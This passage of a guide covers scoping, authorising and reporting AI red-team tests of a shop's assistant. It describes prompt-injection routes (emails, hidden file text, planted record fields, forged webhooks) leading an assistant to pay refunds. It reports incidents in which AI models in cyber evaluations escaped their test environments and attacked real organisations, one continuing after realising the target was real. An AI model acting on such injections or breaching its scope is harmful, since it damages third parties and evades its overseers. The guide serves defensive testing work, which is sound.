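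Two other surveys indicate why the missing number matters. Netskope (2026), a security vendor, reported that AI agents had write access to collaboration tools at 53% of organisations and to email at 40%. In a 2026 survey by Akamai, which sells API security, 42% of respondents attributed security events to the APIs behind AI applications, agents and models. Both companies profit from worry about these connections, and Akamai's respondents may have misattributed the events. But if the figures are roughly right, tests that stop at the chat window leave out connections that many companies already use.

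The security company CyberCX found at least one severe flaw in half of its AI penetration tests in 2025, compared with 26% of its tests of ordinary web applications, according to Shadow AI Watch. Customers chose to pay for these tests, perhaps because they already suspected a problem or had just launched something new, so the rate may not hold for AI systems in general. It also doesn't show whether the severe flaws were in the model, an integration or an API.

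None of these figures measures how many AI tests include integrations, webhooks or mobile APIs. Testing companies could count how often their old scope documents list these surfaces and compare that with where severe flaws later turned up.

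## Writing the scope, getting permission and reporting coverage

Nobody could make that count from a scope that covers "the assistant and everything connected to it". cph-sec's *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* gives wording of this kind as a common mistake in statements of work (SOWs), the contracts that contain the scope. The shop can fit its scope on one page and still give every entry point its own row:

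| Entry point | Owner | Environment | Test identity | Permitted methods | Forbidden effects | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Support manager | Test copy, then live | Customers Anna and Ben | Direct injection | Refunds above one euro | Money reaches a card outside the test |
| Mobile API, all versions | App developer | Test copy, then live | Anna and Ben | Altered requests and record numbers | Changes to a real customer's data | A real customer's record appears |
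| Support mailbox | Support manager | Test copy | A stranger's address | Injected emails and attachments | Mail to real customers | A message leaves the test system |
| File upload | Web developer | Test copy | Anna | False file types, hidden text | Requests to other companies | A parser contacts an unlisted address |
| Customer record | Database administrator | Test copy | Anna writes, a test employee reads | Planted names and delivery notes | Text in real customers' records | Planted text appears in the live shop |
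| Payment webhook | Finance manager | Test copy | A sender without the secret | Forged, altered and repeated events | Attacks on the payment company | A live order changes |
| Photo service callback | Web developer | Test copy | Two test jobs | False and swapped results | Attacks on the photo service | A live conversation changes |
| Delivery updates | Web developer | Test copy | A test business customer | Internal and redirecting addresses | Requests to other companies | The server contacts an unlisted address |

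Anna and Ben are the testers' own accounts, and the test copy is a second installation of the shop's system with invented customers. The owner is a named person who can answer questions about the entry point and switch it off. devansh also wants each component's version recorded. The shop can put versions, addresses and diagrams in an appendix and keep this page for use when something goes wrong.

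The last two columns list the effects testers must not cause on purpose and the stop conditions that show they may be causing one by accident. A stop condition has to be something testers can observe. "Serious disruption" is too vague, because testers could disagree about what counts as serious while refunds are still being issued. In one of cph-sec's sample rules, testers report a critical flaw within an hour and pause until the client's contact replies. cph-sec recommends at least two contacts on each side. That way, someone can still reply if one of them is on holiday.

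Every exclusion also needs a row:

| Excluded | Reason | Accepted risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company's servers | The shop can't authorize the test | A flaw there could produce false events with valid signatures | Finance manager |
| Mail provider's servers | The shop can't authorize the test | A flaw there could expose customers' messages | IT manager |
| Floods of requests | They could take the live shop offline | An attacker could run up the model bill | IT manager |
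| Christmas returns form | Developers haven't finished it | The form could go live untested | Web developer |

The risk column makes people think about what they are leaving out. A manager who agrees to exclude "third-party systems" may hesitate to sign a sentence about exposed customer messages. The last column prevents a repeat of McHire, where two companies may each have left the staff login to the other. Some exclusions also need an end date. The one for the returns form, for example, should expire before the form goes live.

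### Who can give permission

The shop can authorize tests only of what it controls, so before the work starts, someone has to read the testing policies of the companies that run its payments, mailbox, servers and language model.

Cloud hosts are fairly permissive. Amazon's AWS lets customers run penetration tests on resources in their own accounts without approval, but not on AWS services themselves. According to Google's *Cloud Security FAQ*, customers don't have to announce a test if it affects only their own projects. Microsoft dropped its approval requirement for Azure in June 2017, but not for its other cloud services, so a shop with servers on Azure and a mailbox on Microsoft 365 can't assume the Azure rule covers both.

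Microsoft also publishes rules of engagement for all its online services, in which it encourages customers to try to break through the boundaries of AI systems, including restrictions in a system prompt, within their own tenant (the customer's separate area of the service). Testers may not use Microsoft's services to phish other people, open data that isn't theirs or overload a service. If they prove a flaw in a Microsoft product, they must report it and go no further with it. At the shop, testers could follow a successful injection from the mailbox into the shop's own refund code, but they couldn't use a flaw in the mail service to explore Microsoft's network.

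Other suppliers, such as the login provider Ory, want to be asked first. Ory's *Penetration Test Policy* requires written approval for any penetration test whose traffic reaches the company's network. Even the test with Anna's and Ben's accounts could need approval if the shop's app used Ory for logins.

It is easy to forget the model supplier, which receives nearly every prompt in the test. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may test systems they own or have permission to test, but they need the company's prior authorization before using jailbreaks or prompt injection to get around the restrictions in its products. It isn't obvious which rule applies when instructions injected through an email trick a shop's Claude-based assistant into paying a refund.

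OpenAI's position is similarly unclear. Its *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team their own applications, while a June 2025 copy of its services agreement forbids customers to bypass its safety mitigations. The two are compatible if testers attack the shop's refund limit but not the model's safety training. That is only an interpretation, so the shop should ask its supplier whether it is correct and file the answer with the scope.

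OpenRouter resells access to many companies' models, and its *Red Teaming* says that most of those companies' terms don't support red teaming. OpenRouter therefore requires approval, which usually takes five business days, and warns that unapproved tests can lead to a ban from the whole platform. If the live assistant used the same account as the tests, a ban would take it offline too.

The testers may also need permission for their own tools. Claude blocks some offensive security work unless the user has joined Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A firm that sells penetration tests has to submit its own application, because its client's approval doesn't cover it. Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks but currently takes longer. The firm then needs a separate approval for client work, which takes about another week. OpenAI's managed testing service, described in *Red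 teaming*, limits customers to assets they own or have express permission to test.

These waiting times are too long for a normal schedule. HackerOne allows about a week for scoping before an AI red-team engagement. A shop that waits until that week to ask its suppliers will probably start testing with half of the answers missing, so it should write to them as soon as it has the inventory.

### Computer-misuse law and safe harbours

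cph-sec warns that testers who go beyond their scope can face prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. According to CyberScoop, the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under this act for good-faith security research. But a prosecutor's policy doesn't change the law or stop a company from suing, and it has no force in other countries. The shop charges in euros and probably falls under European law, so it needs a lawyer who knows the rules where the shop, the testers and the servers are.

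A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. Older safe harbours covered ordinary security flaws but left it unclear whether they also covered jailbreaks, so in January HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate one for AI research, which its customers can adopt. It covers tests such as attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. However, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* states that adopting either safe harbour does not change a programme's scope.

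One company's promise also doesn't bind another. Under its bug bounty terms, before GitHub shares details of a report with another affected company, it gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. The shop's testers would need a similar commitment from the payment company if their work reached its servers.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluations. Some policies have probably changed since, but gaps remain. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, covers technical flaws in the company's information systems but excludes red teaming of its models.

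A signed contract protects a hired team better than any safe harbour, because it names the systems, dates and people. A safe harbour is more useful for outside researchers, like the two who looked into McHire. The shop could publish one so that others can report flaws without fear of a lawsuit.

### Testing a service that belongs to someone else

If the payment company refuses a test, or doesn't answer, the shop can still test much of the connection.

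The shop can use the payment provider's sandbox, a separate environment without real money. Stripe's *Sandboxes* explains that card networks don't process sandbox payments, and that a Stripe customer can invite outsiders without showing them live data. The shop should check how separate its sandbox is, because Stripe's *Testing use cases* warns that the company's older test mode shares some settings with the live account.

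Access to a sandbox doesn't include permission to attack it. In *Testing*, the payment gateway CentroBill forbids malicious data and attempts to bypass validation in its staging environment, and requires anyone who wants to run a penetration test to ask first. A payment reference containing a hidden instruction might well count as malicious data there, even though entering a reference is normal for a customer.

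The shop can also write a small program that simulates the payment service. Testers can do whatever they like with it, including making it return malformed responses or a refund confirmation containing an injection. But the simulation includes only what the shop's developers know about the real service. If they forget that the payment company includes the customer's reference in its refund response, the simulation will omit it and the test will miss any injection placed there.

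In a joint test, both companies sign the scope and the provider's engineers monitor their own system. This gives the best evidence because nobody has to guess how the other system behaves. It also takes the longest to arrange, and a large payment company has little reason to do it for one small shop. The photo service, which may be a small company itself, is more likely to agree.

The shop can always test its own side alone. Testers send forged events to its webhook and record its outgoing requests, but block those requests from leaving the test network. This shows what the shop would send and accept, but not how the provider handles a strange request, so the provider's handling goes in the table of exclusions.

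### Actions with real consequences

Snyk, a security company, offers an automated red-teaming scanner. Snyk's *AI Red Teaming* recommends using a development or staging system and test accounts. It also tells users to leave out any application whose actions could cost money or disrupt work, such as one that emails staff, opens tickets or calls expensive outside services.

This is reasonable advice for this scanner, which launches attacks automatically and has no way to cancel a running scan. Applied to the whole engagement, it would exclude the shop's assistant, because the assistant sends email and pays refunds. The testers could then test only a chatbot that can't take actions, which doesn't pose the risks the shop needs a red team to find. The test should include sending email and paying refunds, and contain their effects.

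Testers can refund their own orders to test cards. The orders should be for a fictitious product, because a forged payment event might otherwise lead the warehouse to ship real goods.

A one-euro cap on refunds during the test should sit behind the shop's own checks, as the last step before the money moves. If the shop instead lowers its normal limit from 50 euros to one euro, the testers learn nothing about the normal limit. If an injected email leads the model to request 500 euros, the log records the request and whether the normal check let it through. The cap then blocks the payment, so the test can find the flaw without the shop losing money. A limit on the daily total is also sensible, since a few hundred one-euro refunds would add up.

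For email, the test copy can use a mail server that accepts every message and puts it in one test mailbox, whatever its address. The server has to report success to the assistant, because an error might make the model give up or try something else, and the testers would then miss the later steps of an attack chain. Tickets can go into a separate queue that no employee handles.

HackerOne recommends a test environment that mirrors production, with as few updates as possible during the test. Test environments rarely match production exactly. The shop's test copy may not have last year's mobile API, and a developer may have given its service accounts different permissions. cph-sec's sample scope excludes production, which is safe but would hide these differences. The shop could finish with a short check of the live system, in which testers compare its filters, permissions and API versions with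 the test copy's and repeat a few harmless attempts with Anna's and Ben's accounts.

Afterwards, somebody has to disable the test accounts, revoke the testers' access and replace any temporary credentials.

### Limits that don't depend on anyone's understanding

Testers increasingly let AI agents carry out the attacks, and an agent may act on a wrong idea of the boundaries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments.

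During tests, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. When the model couldn't reach the simulated target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed old transcripts, months after the first one. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a test stayed within its scope.

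Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. That may be right, but one of the three models realised it was attacking a real company and carried on in all four relevant runs. Better wording would help, but it can't be the only safeguard.

This is Anthropic's own account, and the company was still discussing an independent review when it published. It began looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days don't establish a pattern across the industry. The shop can justify a firewall rule without such a pattern because the rule takes little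 work to add.

The test network should allow connections only to the testers' own server, the model supplier and any sandbox in the scope. Invented companies should have addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register. Before the first attack, the testers should check that the network blocks other connections by requesting an outside web page, the live database and the real payment service from each test machine. All three requests must fail. Anthropic lists this kind of check and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

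Network limits can fail too. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, and the Claude models used an open connection. Somebody therefore has to watch the test while it runs and be able to stop it immediately, so a scanner without a stop button can't be used on anything connected to live services.

### How many attempts are enough

A forged webhook with a bad signature should fail every time, so a few attempts are usually enough to test the check. A model's output varies, and the testers have to decide how often to try. If an attack works with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

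1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Testers need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing an attack that works 2% of the time. This is the smallest whole number *n* for which 0.98^*n* is no more than 0.05, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 is about 148.3.

| How often the attack works | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula also helps interpret a test in which nothing went wrong. If 60 attempts produce no refund, the testers can calculate the success rate at which that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)^60 to 0.05 gives 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of attempts is a quick approximation, which gives 5%. The report should state that the attack probably works less than 5% of the time. A rate just below 5% would still be a problem for the shop, since an attacker who sent 100 emails would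 almost certainly get a refund.

An ordinary test is unlikely to find very rare failures. Anthropic found its six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so the risk was evidently much higher there than in most others. Looking for unusual setups, such as an invented company with a real company's name, would have been a better use of time than adding runs.

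### Why attackers don't fit the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that one result doesn't affect the next. Someone who reads the assistant's reply, works out why the email failed and writes a better one breaks both assumptions. Chen and colleagues' injections against web agents became far more successful after automated revisions. Repeating the original text any number of times would not have predicted that improvement.

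Repeating one wording can mislead testers even without a clever attacker. Suppose one wording in ten always gets a refund and the rest never do. A tester who picks a wording at random and sends it 60 times has a 90% chance of seeing no refunds and wrongly concluding that the refund rate is below 5%. A tester who sends 60 different random wordings has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one refund.

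Real attacks lie between these extremes, so the testers should use many wordings and repeat each a few times. They should also reserve some attempts for a person who can read the replies and revise the attack. The upper bound then applies only to the kinds of attack they tried, which the report has to list. For the revised attacks, the report should give the number of attempts and the time spent, but no upper bound.

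### Breadth or depth on a fixed budget

HackerOne sells its AI red-teaming engagements in blocks of 15 or 30 days, so a client has to decide what to leave out. The shop's ranking contained 20 possible pairs of source and outcome that depend on the model, and the testers rated six of them high. With a budget of 900 attempts, they could divide the work in these ways:

| Plan | Attempts | Chance of seeing an attack that works 2% of the time | Chance of seeing one that works 20% of the time |
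|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 45 on each of the 20 pairs | 60% | Over 99% |
| Depth | 150 on each of the six high-rated pairs | 95% on those six, none on the rest | Over 99% on those six, none on the rest |
| Mixed | 115 on each of the six, 15 on each of the rest | 90% on the six, 26% on the rest | Over 99% on the six, 96% on the rest |

If every pair had one attack that worked 2% of the time, the broad plan would find about 12 of the 20, the mixed plan nine and the deep plan six. An attempt on a new pair is more likely to add a finding than another attempt on a pair that has already been tested many times. Dingeto and Leeney's results are consistent with this, since most of their successful attacks worked on the first try.

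However, counting flaws favours breadth too much, because a rude answer counts as much as a refund sent to a stranger. Some attempts also take more work than others. The hundredth email takes seconds, while the first delivery update to a hostile address requires a server and somebody to read its logs. A tester who has spent three days on the mailbox may also have worked out how the filter reacts, which the table can't show.

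The mixed plan is probably best for the shop. Its short first pass would catch most of the frequent failures anywhere in the system, and the testers would then use the ranking to assign the remaining attempts. If a low-rated pair fails in the first pass, they can move attempts there. Testing in depth makes more sense in a second engagement, when the first has already dealt with the easy flaws, or when a single action, such as a large payout, accounts for most of the risk.

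### A report that shows what nobody tested

Most test reports list the flaws the testers found, so a reader who sees no entry for the mobile API can't tell whether it was sound or nobody looked. The shop should ask for a coverage table and agree on what its labels mean before the test. "Tested" could mean the testers made all the planned attempts in a setup that matched production, and could see the effects. "Partly tested" would mean they made some attempts but didn't meet all of these conditions. Everything else would be "untested", including whatever the scope excluded.

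With invented results, part of the table might look like this:

| Entry point and outcome | Status | Work done | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, refund | Tested | 115 attempts with 23 wordings | Two refunds | Repeat after the fix |
| Web chat, refund | Tested | 115 attempts with 23 wordings | No refund | Attacks of other kinds |
| Uploaded file, refund | Partly tested | 60 attempts with photos | No refund | PDFs |
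| Payment webhook, changed order | Partly tested | Forged events in the simulated service's format | Server rejected all of them | Genuine events from the payment company |
| Last year's mobile API, other customers' conversations | Untested | None, because the test copy lacks this version | Unknown | Two-account test on the live system |
| Payment company's servers | Untested | None, because the shop had no permission | Unknown | Ask for the company's own test report |

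Four of the six rows had some testing, but a manager who read only "67% covered" wouldn't know that the untested third includes an API through which a criminal might read customers' conversations. The untested rows belong on the first page of the report, next to the worst findings.

The table also prevents a later argument about whether the testers overlooked something. If someone breaks in through a PDF, the shop will know from the table that the testers hadn't reached PDFs.

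The report should also record where the testers reached the limits of the scope. cph-sec has them compare their logs with the rules of engagement after the test and note every question about a boundary. If they find something outside the scope, such as a webhook missing from the inventory, they describe it without exploiting it. The shop can then add a row for it to the next scope.

### When the results expire

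A coverage table describes the system on the days of the test. The shop can decide in advance which changes make a row out of date:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, new model version or fine-tuning | Every pair that depends on the model |
| Edited system prompt or input filter | The same pairs, starting with the high-rated ones |
| New tool or wider permission | Every source that could trigger the new action |
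| New collection of documents | Whether each user sees only what they may open |
| Updated parser or image library | File uploads and email attachments |
| New webhook, callback URL or signing secret | Forged, altered and repeated requests |
| New app release or API version | The two-account test on every version that still responds |
| Fix for a finding | The original attack and new variants, by every route |

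Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a company's own data, belongs in the first row because, as devansh points out, it can weaken the model's safety training. devansh also warns that an assistant that is safe with one set of documents may leak personal data when somebody adds another. Some companies fine-tune weekly, add plugins monthly and update their documents daily.

Nobody can repeat a two-week test that often. The shop could run a small set of automated attacks on the test copy every night and call the testers back when one succeeds or when a larger change is due. The nightly set will mostly catch old flaws that have returned, so it needs new attacks from time to time. If the supplier allows it, the shop should also keep the model version fixed, because otherwise the first row of the table could apply even when nobody at the shop has changed anything.

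The contract should cover retests after a fix. HackerOne notes that testers can recheck some problems quickly, while many AI safety flaws require a broader remedy, such as retraining the model. If the shop depends on its supplier for that remedy, the fix may arrive months after the testers have left. devansh includes a retest window in the scope's timeline, and the shop can agree on the price of the retest at the same time.

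Rows can also go out of date when someone publishes a new attack, even if nothing at the shop has changed. Before Trail of Bits published its image-scaling attack, a tester could reasonably have marked photo uploads as tested without trying that attack. So each row should have an expiry date, perhaps six months away for the refund tool and a year for a form that only collects questions.
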